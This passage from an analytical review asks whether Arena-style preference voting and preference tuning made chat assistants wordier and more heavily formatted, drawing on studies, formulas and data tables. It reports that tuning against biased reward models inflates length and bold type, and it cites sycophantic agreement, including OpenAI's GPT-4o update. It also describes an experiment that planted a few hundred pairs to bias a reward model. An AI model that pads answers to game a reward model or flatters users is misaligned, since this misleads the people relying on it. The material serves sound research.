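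Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting the Compar:IA ranking for style brings it closer to seven outside benchmarks of ability, as it should if style only misled voters. Adjusting for formatting lowered the rank correlation on all seven, though never by a statistically clear margin. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 for the raw ranking to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. The comparisons covered between 10 and 38 models and left out some of those that moved furthest, so they don't show that the adjustment makes the ranking worse. But they also don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking is more accurate than the raw one.

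Adjusted scores are also harder to interpret when a model rarely varies the length of its answers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which applies style control to an automatic test, describes the method as estimating what people would prefer "if everyone has the same style". Doing this for a particular model requires both short and long answers from it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for a similar length adjustment in AlpacaEval, another automatic test. If a model is almost always verbose, its adjusted score is partly a guess based on how other models fare when they are brief.

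*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people say they value with how they rate answers. Length had the most weight of any feature in the ratings, although the survey of priorities didn't include it. When participants gave their reasons in their own words, 32% praised detail and 12% praised brevity. This suggests that many people experience longer answers as more informative, though it doesn't show that they are right.

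### Experiments with human judges

In a 2024 post, LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and Markdown. Arena does not appear to have published any. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), the copy of the post on Arena's site, still describes the trials as a plan. Arena did related work in 2026, including a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account.

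Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the effect of length in *JudgmentBench*, where they asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. To separate length from quality, the researchers kept the best version and had the model write a new weaker version that was as many words above the best one as the old weaker version had been below it. If the best version had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, for example, the replacement had about 1,300.

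Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons with the new versions. The best version, which had won 70.3% of the original comparisons, won 43.7% against the longer versions.

Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length by assuming that being longer had helped the best version exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it. Under that assumption, length accounts for 13.3 percentage points of the best version's original lead, which is half the size of the later drop. That is about two-thirds of the lead, and everything else accounts for the remaining 7.0 points.

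This is stronger evidence than a regression because the researchers changed the length themselves. It also shows that experienced professionals, not only casual website visitors, can favour the longer of two texts. But the researchers did not hold the content fixed. A model that has to write 600 more words may fill them with useful analysis, as Yang and colleagues point out, so some of the 13.3 points could again reflect a preference for substance.

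One experiment held the words fixed, but it varied how quickly they appeared, not the answer's length or formatting. In March 2026, Compar:IA began storing answers to repeated prompts to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly chose whether to have the model write a new answer, which appeared gradually as usual, or to show a stored one in a fraction of a second. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?* that showing a stored answer lowered its chance of winning by about 26 percentage points. In a comparison of 265 texts that received votes in both forms, they won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once.

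Voters explained these choices by citing the content of the answers. They were more likely to call the replayed text superficial or incorrect and less likely to call it complete, even though every word was the same. So presentation can change votes by a wide margin even when the content is identical, and the reasons voters give, including praise for detail, are weak evidence of what influenced them.

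The same study suggests that style coefficients may not measure the effect of style alone. Scale AI had found that its users favoured answers that took longer to load, and suggested that users saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. On Compar:IA, congestion at the companies hosting the models sometimes slowed answers regardless of their content. Slower answers did not detectably win more often, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the wait. The sites and their users differ, but Scale's coefficient may well have reflected something else about slow answers, such as the extra reasoning behind them. A length coefficient could likewise reflect other qualities of long answers.

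The obvious way to test whether arena voters reward formatting is to show them the same answer with or without its Markdown, at random. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for this experiment in September 2026. It would be fairly easy, since software can remove bold type and headers without changing the words. Testing length is harder, because someone has to write padding that adds nothing, and readers may disagree about whether it adds something.

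### What developers stood to gain

A developer that wants a high rank has a reason to make answers longer whether voters like length itself, which padding provides, or completeness, which takes more words. Arena could therefore have pushed developers towards longer answers even if its voters were judging well. Whether voters reward padding matters more for the complaint that the leaderboard made assistants worse.

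The size of the incentive depended on the feature and on how the developer's model already wrote. A developer with a terse model had a good deal to gain from longer answers. The gain was much smaller for a model that already wrote at length, if the diminishing returns on Compar:IA also hold on Arena. Bold type and a cheerful tone probably offered smaller gains. Emoji offered almost none on average, so if assistants came to use more of them, the average preference of Arena's voters is a poor explanation.

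It does not follow that any developer acted on these incentives.

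## Whether training on preferences produces the style

The strongest causal evidence on whether preference tuning produces the style comes from experiments in which researchers tune one model on different preference data and compare how the resulting models write. In one experiment, tuning on data with a mild preference for longer answers more than tripled the length of a model's answers, while tuning on other data from the same project left length almost unchanged. No published experiment seems to have tuned a model on Arena votes and then measured its style.

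### How a mild preference grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a formula for how preference tuning changes a model's behaviour. The paper focuses on agreement with users' false beliefs, but the formula holds for any feature of an answer that has an upper limit, including length, which developers cap.

Training has two aims: a high average score from the reward model, and staying close to the starting model. Let $\beta$ be the weight of the first aim relative to the second. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

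$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_\beta$ the tuned one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the starting model gives a short answer half the time and a long one the other half, and people pick the long one in 57% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to those choices will score the long answer higher by $\ln(57/43) \approx 0.28$. At $\beta = 1$, the tuned model writes the long answer 57% of the time, the same rate at which people pick it. At $\beta = 5$ it does so 80% of the time, and at $\beta = 10$ it does so 94% of the time, even though people still prefer the long answer only slightly.

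When $\beta$ is small, the change in average length $L$ is roughly

$$E_\beta[L] - E_0[L] \approx \beta\, \mathrm{Cov}_0(L, r)$$

The covariance is measured across the starting model's own answers to a prompt, and it is positive if the longer ones tend to score higher, whatever the reason. So answers will get longer at first whether voters like length itself or completeness. Later, a reward model that tracked completeness would stop rewarding extra words once the answer was complete, but one that used length as a shortcut would keep rewarding padding.

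A reward model that treats length as a sign of quality can also lead a chat model to write answers much longer than any in the preference data. If annotators compared answers of 200 and 240 words, the reward model may score a 1,000-word answer even higher, although nobody judged an answer that long. During reinforcement learning, the chat model repeatedly writes new answers and is trained on the reward model's scores, so its answers can get slightly longer with each batch.

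Researchers knew about this problem while the style was changing. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work by Singhal and colleagues on needlessly long answers, and lists Park and colleagues (2024) among those who proposed countering them by including answer length in the training objective. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that this kind of training greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the data.

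### Three reward models, three styles

The clearest demonstration comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released about 40,000 comparisons, each between answers from two different models, with at least three annotators per comparison. Scale AI recruited the annotators for the general, science and coding prompts, and a translation company, Translated, recruited those for prompts in other languages. In every subset, the preferred answers were longer and had more formatting than the rejected ones:

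| Preferred answers compared with rejected ones | General | Science | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | +8.7% | +10.6% | +19.4% | +3.6% |
| Headings | +193% | +120% | +120% | +263% |
| Bold passages | +52% | +43% | +65% | +77% |
| List items | +14% | +18% | +32% | +7% |

The percentages for headings look enormous because headings were rare. In the general subset, preferred answers averaged 0.12 of them and rejected answers 0.04.

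Wang and colleagues fitted one reward model to the three English subsets and another to the multilingual subset. They first tested both on pairs in which one answer is correct and the other contains a planted error. When both answers were short, each model scored the correct one higher about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's rate fell to 60% and the multilingual model's only to 78%. The English model had evidently learned to score longer answers higher, even when they were wrong.

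They then used each reward model, along with an older NVIDIA one as a baseline, to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. These are the averages per answer on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena:

| | Before tuning | English reward model | Baseline reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3,020 | 10,203 | 3,558 | 2,946 |
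| Headings | 0.6 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Bold passages | 5.5 | 20.1 | 12.2 | 4.8 |
| List items | 10.2 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 8.4 |

Two other sets of prompts gave similar results. Across all three sets, the English reward model lengthened answers by 238 to 279%, and the baseline lengthened them by 10 to 26%. The multilingual reward model shortened answers by 2.5% on one set and 4.8% on another, and left their length unchanged on the third.

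One prompt was a request for a folk-style melody in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The untuned model wrote a tune and briefly explained the symbols. After tuning with the English reward model, it began with a guide to the notation, then gave the tune, a line-by-line commentary, a list of software for playing it and five tips for composing another. Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of answer is useful to beginners and that anyone else can skip the extra sections, but they concede that not all of it will help real users.

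Preference tuning therefore doesn't inherently make answers longer, since the same starting model became much wordier or very slightly terser depending on whose choices trained the reward model. But average differences between preferred and rejected answers don't predict the outcome well. In the multilingual subset, preferred answers were 3.6% longer than rejected ones, yet the tuned model's answers did not grow. Preferred answers also had 77% more bold type, a bigger gap than in any English subset, yet bold type in the tuned model's answers fell or stayed level. The formula suggests that this can happen because the effect of tuning depends on whether longer or bolder answers score higher among those the starting model would write itself, while annotators were comparing answers from other models.

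The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because Wang and colleagues tuned each model on prompts from its reward model's training set. The English and multilingual versions therefore differed in prompts as well as reward models. The tripling in length is far too large to dismiss for this reason, but the different prompts could easily explain the small differences.

Longer answers were also associated with higher scores. On Arena-Hard, where a language model acts as judge, the untuned model scored 62.4, the multilingual version 69.8, the baseline version 80.7 and the English version 87.0. Some of that gain may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers. But the multilingual version gained about seven points with slightly shorter answers, so a model can improve on this test without becoming wordier.

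None of these annotators were voting on Arena. They worked for contractors and followed written guidelines, and their preferences were enough to produce an extreme version of the style. This strengthens the case that preference tuning causes the style and weakens the case that the leaderboard in particular does.

### Planting a taste for bold type

Zhang and colleagues presented experiments on formatting at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They first compared winning and losing answers in existing data. In about 50,000 Arena votes, winners averaged 192 words and losers 160. Bold type appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers, lists in 39% and 32%, and exclamation marks in 19% and 16%. The difference in bold type was larger in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge and 43% of winners and 17% of losers used it.

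Gaps like these mix style with quality, so Zhang and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. For example, they took 200 answers containing bold type, removed the bold, and had GPT-4 and six open preference models compare the two versions. GPT-4 favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. It favoured answers with emoji 87% of the time and answers with lists 76%. Five of the six open models also favoured bold, with win rates from 77.5% to 99%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a separate study of preference models, similarly reports that they chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60%.

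People did not judge these matched pairs, so the votes are still the only evidence of human taste. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people, like GPT-4, prefer longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative opening such as "Sure", but do not share its preference for emoji. A developer that replaced human annotators with a language model judge could therefore have trained its assistant to use emoji that few people wanted. This is speculative, and win rates for emoji ranged from 15 to 97% across the open models.

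Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold type or lists from a public dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time, close to chance. They then added matched pairs in which the version with the list was always marked as better. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model scored the list version higher 71.5% of the time, and at 0.7% the figure was 77.5%. For bold type, 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removals, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

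A reward model would need many more Arena votes than planted pairs to learn the same preference for formatting. The planted pairs were identical apart from the formatting, and the formatted version won every time. In Arena votes, the answers differ in many ways and the plainer one often wins.

To test whether the bias carried over to a model's writing, Zhang and colleagues built both preferences into one reward model and used it to tune an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had previously learned only from example answers. They compared three methods. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and worst, and the model learns to favour the best. Iterative DPO repeats this for three rounds, with new answers each time. PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, has the model learn from its own new answers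 throughout training.

| Share of answers containing | Bold type | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.4% | 27% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 45% |
| DPO, three rounds | 27% | 56% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% |

All three methods used the same number of prompts. Formatting grew most when the model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, as expected if each round builds on the last. The penalty in the DPO runs corresponds to $\beta = 10$ in the formula above, though training can stop well short of the ideal solution. Scores on mathematics and coding tests changed by less than four points, so a large improvement in ability can't explain the new formatting.

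Preference training also increased formatting without planted examples. Two other research groups had tuned the same starting model with reward models built from larger preference datasets. One resulting model used bold type in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 49%, and the other used bold in 8% and lists in 57%. Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on data with all bold type and lists removed still made a different version of Llama 3 use more of both.

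Selection alone can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues had an unmodified model write 256 answers to each prompt and kept the one that their biased reward model scored highest. The share of answers with bold type rose from 43% to 52%, and the share with lists from 57% to 64%. A developer that picks the candidate model with the most votes is selecting in a similar way, though from far fewer candidates.

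### What training on Arena data did

Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Cohere, did train on Arena data. They fine-tuned three copies of a base model with 7 billion parameters, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three training mixtures. The rest came from Cohere's collection of example answers on mathematics, code, languages and following instructions.

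They then had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On these Arena-like prompts, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the 30% copy 42.7% and the 70% copy 49.9%. Arena data did not improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

Singh and colleagues present this as a sign that developers can overfit to Arena, and the evidence for that is fairly persuasive. We can learn little about style from it, because they don't report the length or formatting of the three copies' answers. The gain could have come from more bullet points, better example answers, or practice on the kind of question that Arena's visitors ask. Some of those questions recur word for word, as 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 did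 in January. Counting words and headings in the three sets of answers would help to separate these explanations.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. If the votes were used at all, they could only have helped choose those answers.

Tuning on the votes themselves would probably lengthen answers, though this is an inference. Winning answers in Zhang and colleagues' Arena sample were 20% longer than losing ones. The gap was 9 to 19% in the English subsets that more than tripled the length of Llama's answers when it was tuned on them. Some of the Arena gap exists because stronger models write more, but an ordinary reward model doesn't adjust for which model wrote an answer, so it would learn from the whole gap. A reward model fitted to Arena votes would therefore probably reward length,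 but so would one fitted to paid annotators' choices. The extra effect of using Arena votes instead of other comparisons could be small, and nobody appears to have measured it.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning matters more

One study found weak effects from preference tuning, which might suggest that it is an unlikely source of the style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared publicly available versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. The amount of data in the supervised stage best predicted a model's results. Adding DPO afterwards did little, and it lowered knowledge scores by one to two points in all three cases tested.

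But this result doesn't carry over to style, because the 19 tests have known correct answers, and a model gains nothing on them by sounding thorough. Feuer and colleagues also ran Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, and there DPO had its largest effects:

| Supervised training data | Knowledge, change after DPO | Arena-Hard before DPO | Arena-Hard after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
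| Magpie | −1.8 | 18.0 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

When Feuer and colleagues asked the judge to mark style, correctness and other qualities separately, the style mark correlated almost perfectly with the overall verdict. They also altered the best model's answers. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while having a model compress the answers, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%. A model that raises its Arena-Hard score without learning more facts may well have done so by writing in a style the judge scores highly, and Feuer and colleagues describe their top scorer as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. This evidence is indirect, since a judge's style mark is not a count of words or headings.

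The supervised stage can also affect style. Before any DPO, the model trained on Magpie scored 14 points higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained on Tulu. If a developer's example answers come from an assistant that writes in lists, its model can learn the habit by imitation before preference tuning begins. Comparing the model before and after preference tuning would then leave out the part of its style that came from supervised training.

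### Tone

The experiments provide much less evidence about enthusiasm. Zhang and colleagues counted exclamation marks in the preference data but tracked only bold type and lists in their training runs. Wang and colleagues measured length and Markdown. The closest evidence concerns agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers from 12,759 Arena battles in which the user made a claim. The winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28% of battles and less agreeable in 20%, and the two were equal in the rest.

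That 8.6-point gap is slightly smaller than the 10.6-point gap in Anthropic's older comparisons, so Arena's voters don't seem unusually fond of agreement. The gap was only 1.5 points in a third dataset, which researchers designed to capture diverse values. As with length, the strength of the preference depends on who is judging and what they are asked to judge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta also trained a small Llama model using scores from a language model judge. Scoring rules that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played these values down. This effect is modest, and it came from written rules rather than people's votes. An assistant can also sound cool or cheerful whether or not it agrees with the user, so the result is weak evidence about emoji and exclamation marks.

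### From open models to commercial assistants

Commercial developers use similar methods on larger models. The difference in size probably matters little, since the amplification formula doesn't depend on size and the effect appeared in models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The greater uncertainty is that developers don't publish which comparisons they train on, how hard they push towards a high reward or whether they penalise length. Any of these could reverse the result. Two subsets of one NVIDIA dataset can lead to very different styles, so knowing that a developer used preference tuning isn't enough to predict what its private dataset would do.

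Penalties can be very effective at limiting length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the reward to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score still rose from 77 to 93. Zhang and colleagues addressed formatting by training a reward model to score quality and formatting separately, then using only the quality score. This cut the reward model's preference for bold type from 89% to about 50%, with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard test.

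*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly warns that penalising one feature may lead training to favour another instead. If a developer penalised only length, its assistant might use more headings and bold type in the same number of words.

Developers also had a reason to watch length, because every extra token costs money to generate. A company is unlikely to triple the length of its assistant's answers without noticing. So where commercial assistants did become much wordier, their developers probably wanted or accepted the extra length. A high rank on Arena is one of several things that could have made it seem worth the expense. Tone is easier to overlook than length, as OpenAI found when it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

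## Comparing successive versions while prompts and voters change

The simplest way to find out whether commercial assistants changed is to measure successive versions and look for a rise in length, formatting and enthusiasm. A clear rise would show that style drifted but not why, because successive versions also differ in training data, size and much else. Even the drift is hard to establish from Arena's records, because the site's visitors changed what they asked over the years and became harder to please.

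### How the mix of prompts changes an average

In an invented example, answers to coding questions average 600 tokens and all other answers average 300. If coding questions make up 15% of prompts, the overall average is 0.15 × 600 + 0.85 × 300 = 345 tokens. If their share rises to 26%, the average becomes 378, an increase of about 10%, even though no model has changed.

To separate the two possible sources of an increase, let $w_k$ be the share of prompts of type $k$, and $\ell_k$ the average length of the answers to them. The overall average is $L = \sum_k w_k \ell_k$, and its change between two dates is exactly

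$$\Delta L = \sum_k \Delta w_k\, \bar{\ell}_k + \sum_k \bar{w}_k\, \Delta \ell_k$$

where $\Delta$ marks a change between the dates and a bar marks the average of the two dates' values. The sum with $\Delta w_k$ is the mix effect, which comes from people asking different things. The sum with $\Delta \ell_k$ is the within-type effect, which comes from longer or shorter answers to the same type of question.

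Suppose that while the coding share rose, answers of both types also became 10% longer, reaching 660 tokens for coding and 330 for the rest. The overall average would rise by 71 tokens, from 345 to 416. The mix effect accounts for 35 of these and the within-type effect for 36, so an analyst who attributed the whole increase to style drift would estimate about twice the true drift.

The within-type effect can still include changes in what people ask for. If programmers first request one-line commands and later request whole programs, coding answers will get longer for reasons unrelated to style. Using narrower types reduces this problem but leaves fewer answers of each type to average.

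Some ways of sorting prompts make the comparison between versions worse. For example, a terse answer may lead a user to ask a follow-up question, so the number of exchanges in a conversation depends partly on how the assistant writes. An analyst who compares only conversations with the same number of exchanges is therefore adjusting for something that style has affected.

### What Arena's visitors asked

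Arena's prompts changed over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of mathematics, coding and multi-turn conversations grew steadily between April 2023 and January 2025. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) also reports significant shifts over time, between user groups and between regions. It illustrates one shift with two prompts written five months apart. The earlier one asks for sentences containing the word "impartial", and the later one asks for detailed instructions to give Midjourney, an image generator. The later request probably calls for a longer answer, whichever model receives it.

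The analysis published with LMArena's July 2025 data release covered more recent battles, from 17 April to 25 July, a period that included the launch of a new interface on 27 May. On the new interface, 25.8% of prompts involved coding, 11.7% creative writing and 6.9% mathematics, while 37.3% counted as "hard". A prompt can belong to several categories. Compared with earlier data, the shares of hard and coding prompts had risen substantially, and the shares of mathematics, creative writing and instruction following (prompts with specific requirements for the answer) had fallen.

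Part of this change came from the labels. A language model assigns the categories, and LMArena had replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3 for this job. It compared the two on a small test set, using the pooled judgements of four larger models as the correct labels. Precision is the share of a labeller's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The number of prompts that a labeller puts in a category is therefore the true number times recall divided by precision, which makes it possible to work out how much each share would have changed if the prompts had stayed the same:

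| Category | Precision, old and new labeller | Recall, old and new labeller | Change due to labeller alone | Change LMArena reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.566, 0.886 | 0.886, 0.698 | −50% | Fall |
| Hard | 0.772, 0.791 | 0.487, 0.599 | +20% | Rise |
| Mathematics | 0.798, 0.832 | 0.896, 0.898 | −4% | Fall |
| Creative writing | 0.838, 0.876 | 0.819, 0.856 | 0% | Fall |

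LMArena attributed the fall in instruction following largely to the new labeller, which fits the first row. By the same arithmetic, the labeller may also have produced some of the rise in hard prompts. The fall in creative writing looks real. These percentages are rough because they assume the labellers perform on Arena's prompts as they did on the test set. The comparison didn't include coding, so it's unclear how much of the rise in coding prompts is real.

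Different ways of classifying prompts also give different shares for coding. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) sorted an LMArena dataset into 400 clusters of similar prompts and put programming at about 30% of the total. In the invented example, a coding share of 30% instead of 26% would add 12 tokens to the average, over a third of the 33 tokens that came from the change in mix. An analyst who uses one set of labels for 2023 and another for 2025 could easily create or hide an effect of this size.

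The new interface also changed the context models receive before they answer. After a vote, a visitor can ask a follow-up question, and the site draws two new models and gives both of them the previous winner's answer. About 30% of votes come from these later rounds. A model given a long answer full of headings may well continue in the same style. LMArena didn't report whether this happens, but it found that the performance of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped less in later rounds when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. A comparison of styles should therefore use only first-round answers.

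LMArena described the style coefficients as "fairly stable" over time. This makes it less likely that the drift happened because voters' preference for long, formatted answers kept growing and developers followed it. A constant preference could still have made answers longer each year if every developer tried to be slightly more thorough than its rivals. The coefficients are based on differences between two answers, so they could stay level while all answers grew longer.

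### Voters who became harder to please

In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues could not tell why the June version of GPT-4 had a lower rating than the March version. Voters might have preferred the March version. But it had left the site at the end of June, so it had never faced the newer models, and prompts or voting habits might have changed since then. They brought it back to compete directly with the June version, which meant that any change in the visitors would affect both. After 1,000 new votes, the March version was still doing well, which made changes in prompts or voters a less likely explanation.

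Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied changes in the voters themselves. They took 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of frozen models. These were either dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0314, or open models with fixed weights. They left out names that a company could redirect to a newer model. For each vote $i$ on a pair $p$ at time $t$, they fitted

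$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{Months}_t + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left side is 1 if the voter chose "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. Each pair has its own baseline, $\alpha_p$, so $\beta$ depends only on how votes on the same two models changed over time.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen model pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

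Harder prompts explain little of the increase. It was still 1.57 points a month after adjustment for language, difficulty, coding, mathematics and conversation length, and 1.30 on easy, single-exchange English prompts.

Individual voters also became harsher. Arena's public log identifies voters by a scrambled version of their network address, which several people may sometimes share. Among addresses that voted over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers' first votes were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI in general improved, though they cannot tell from their data whether voters had higher standards or were reading more closely.

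This trend doesn't show in the site's overall figures because the models improved over the same period. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles in August 2024, almost the same as the 19.4% in May 2023.

Rising standards could also explain some of the complaints about padding. A reader who was impressed by a page of headings and bullet points in 2023 might find the same page tiresome two years later. This is speculation, because the log contains no text and the votes end in August 2024. But the possibility is a reason to measure style directly instead of inferring it from how satisfied people are.

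Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier. When they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, and the estimated trend in that share was 0.00 points a month. Given the margin of error, the share could have risen or fallen by up to about 1.9 points in total over the seven months. It had fallen during 2023, when there were fewer votes and models, and levelled off around December.

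This steadiness is consistent with LMArena's stable style coefficients, but it is weaker evidence about style because the "stronger" model may owe its rating partly to style, and the average could hide opposite changes in different pairs. Estimating the length coefficient month by month, using only frozen pairs, would be a better test. The log records every answer's token count, which would make this estimate possible, but Chen and colleagues did not report it.

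### What a frozen model's answer length can reveal

Researchers can also use a frozen model to estimate how much changes in prompts alone lengthen answers. Because the model gets no new training, a 10% rise in its average answer length over a year must come either from people asking for different things or from the company running the model changing a setting, such as the limit on answer length or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message). If the settings stay the same, the 10% measures the effect of prompts. Suppose average length across successive versions grew by 30% over the same year. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 gives about 1.18, so changes in the models account for an increase of about 18%.

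Chen and colleagues estimated the trend in answer length for 40 frozen models, mainly to find out whether companies had changed how they ran the models. They held fixed the opponent, the prompt's length and whether the prompt was in English. The table shows some of the results, and its last column compounds the monthly trend over the period in which they observed each model.

| Model | Months observed | Change per month | Standard error | Total change |
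|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 13.1 | −0.1% | 0.9 | −1% |
| gpt-4-0613 | 13.6 | +0.1% | 0.7 | +1% |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 9.3 | +1.0% | 1.0 | +10% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 6.6 | −4.0% | 1.0 | −23% |
| claude-3-opus-20240229 | 5.4 | −3.2% | 1.1 | −16% |
| llama-3-70b-instruct | 3.9 | +5.9% | 1.0 | +26% |

The two oldest GPT-4 snapshots wrote answers of almost constant length for more than a year. This suggests that changes in what people asked had little effect on length, but the estimates are imprecise. For gpt-4-0314, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 22% over the whole period to a rise of about 24%. Adjusting for prompt length and language also removes part of the effect of changing prompts.

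The results for the other models are harder to interpret. Of the 40 estimates, 25 were positive and 15 negative, and only eight models passed Chen and colleagues' test for stable length. In the spring and summer of 2024, Llama 3's answers grew longer while Claude 3 Opus's grew shorter, although both models answered visitors to the same site. A change in prompts could lengthen one model's answers and shorten another's, but changes in settings seem at least as likely to be the cause.

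Whatever the reason, Llama 3's answers grew by about a quarter in four months without any new training. A change of that size between two versions would look like a deliberate change of style. So raw answer lengths from Arena can be misleading even when the analyst knows which model wrote each answer.

### Asking every version the same questions

An alternative is to give every version the same prompts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this early on in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, with tasks ranging from mathematics to opinion surveys. They found that the March and June 2023 versions of the same model, whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, could behave very differently.

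In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured unnecessary length in 76 models with YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that each need only a short answer. Sixty are empty or ambiguous messages such as "help" or "42", to which a good reply is a brief request for clarification. Another 126 are factual questions, and 118 ask for a single line of code.

For each prompt, Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest answer that they considered correct, clear and sufficient. If that answer has $B$ characters and the model's answer has $L$, the model scores

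$$\max(0,\, L - B)$$

One prompt asks for a command that counts the lines in a file. The command, `wc -l file.txt`, has 14 characters. An answer that also explains how it works has 173 characters and scores 159, the difference between the two lengths. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median scores for the three types of prompt. Using medians keeps a few very long answers from dominating the result.

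For OpenAI's main models, in order of release, the scores in excess characters were:

| Model | YapIndex, with 95% margin | Ambiguous messages | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 22.7 ± 4.8 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| gpt-4 | 51.2 ± 20.6 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| gpt-4-turbo | 252.5 ± 36.8 | 78.5 | 63 | 616 |
| gpt-4o | 167.2 ± 16.6 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| gpt-4.1 | 168.0 ± 19.6 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 328 |
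| gpt-5 | 100.7 ± 22.8 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| gpt-5.1 | 111.8 ± 22.6 | 214 | 44 | 77.5 |
| gpt-5.2 | 86.8 ± 16.7 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

Between 2023 and 2025, excess length rose about fivefold from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then fell by about two-thirds by GPT-5.2. The later models are still wordier than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nearly 90% of the jump to GPT-4 Turbo came from one-line coding requests rather than a general change in how the models write. The median answer to those requests went from about 80 unnecessary characters to about 600, while the median excess for factual questions never exceeded 84 characters, or roughly a sentence.

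GPT-5 answered coding requests and factual questions with almost no padding, but its replies to ambiguous messages had nearly five times as much excess text as GPT-4o's. If a user sends only "42", an assistant could reasonably guess what they meant or ask. Someone who thinks guessing is helpful would consider GPT-5 the least padded model in the table.

The trend also depends on which model represents each release. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from the same release as GPT-5, scored 250.5, almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4.1 mini scored 75.7, less than half as much as GPT-4.1. A series of OpenAI's smaller models would therefore rise where the main series falls.

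### Names, settings and a second set of prompts

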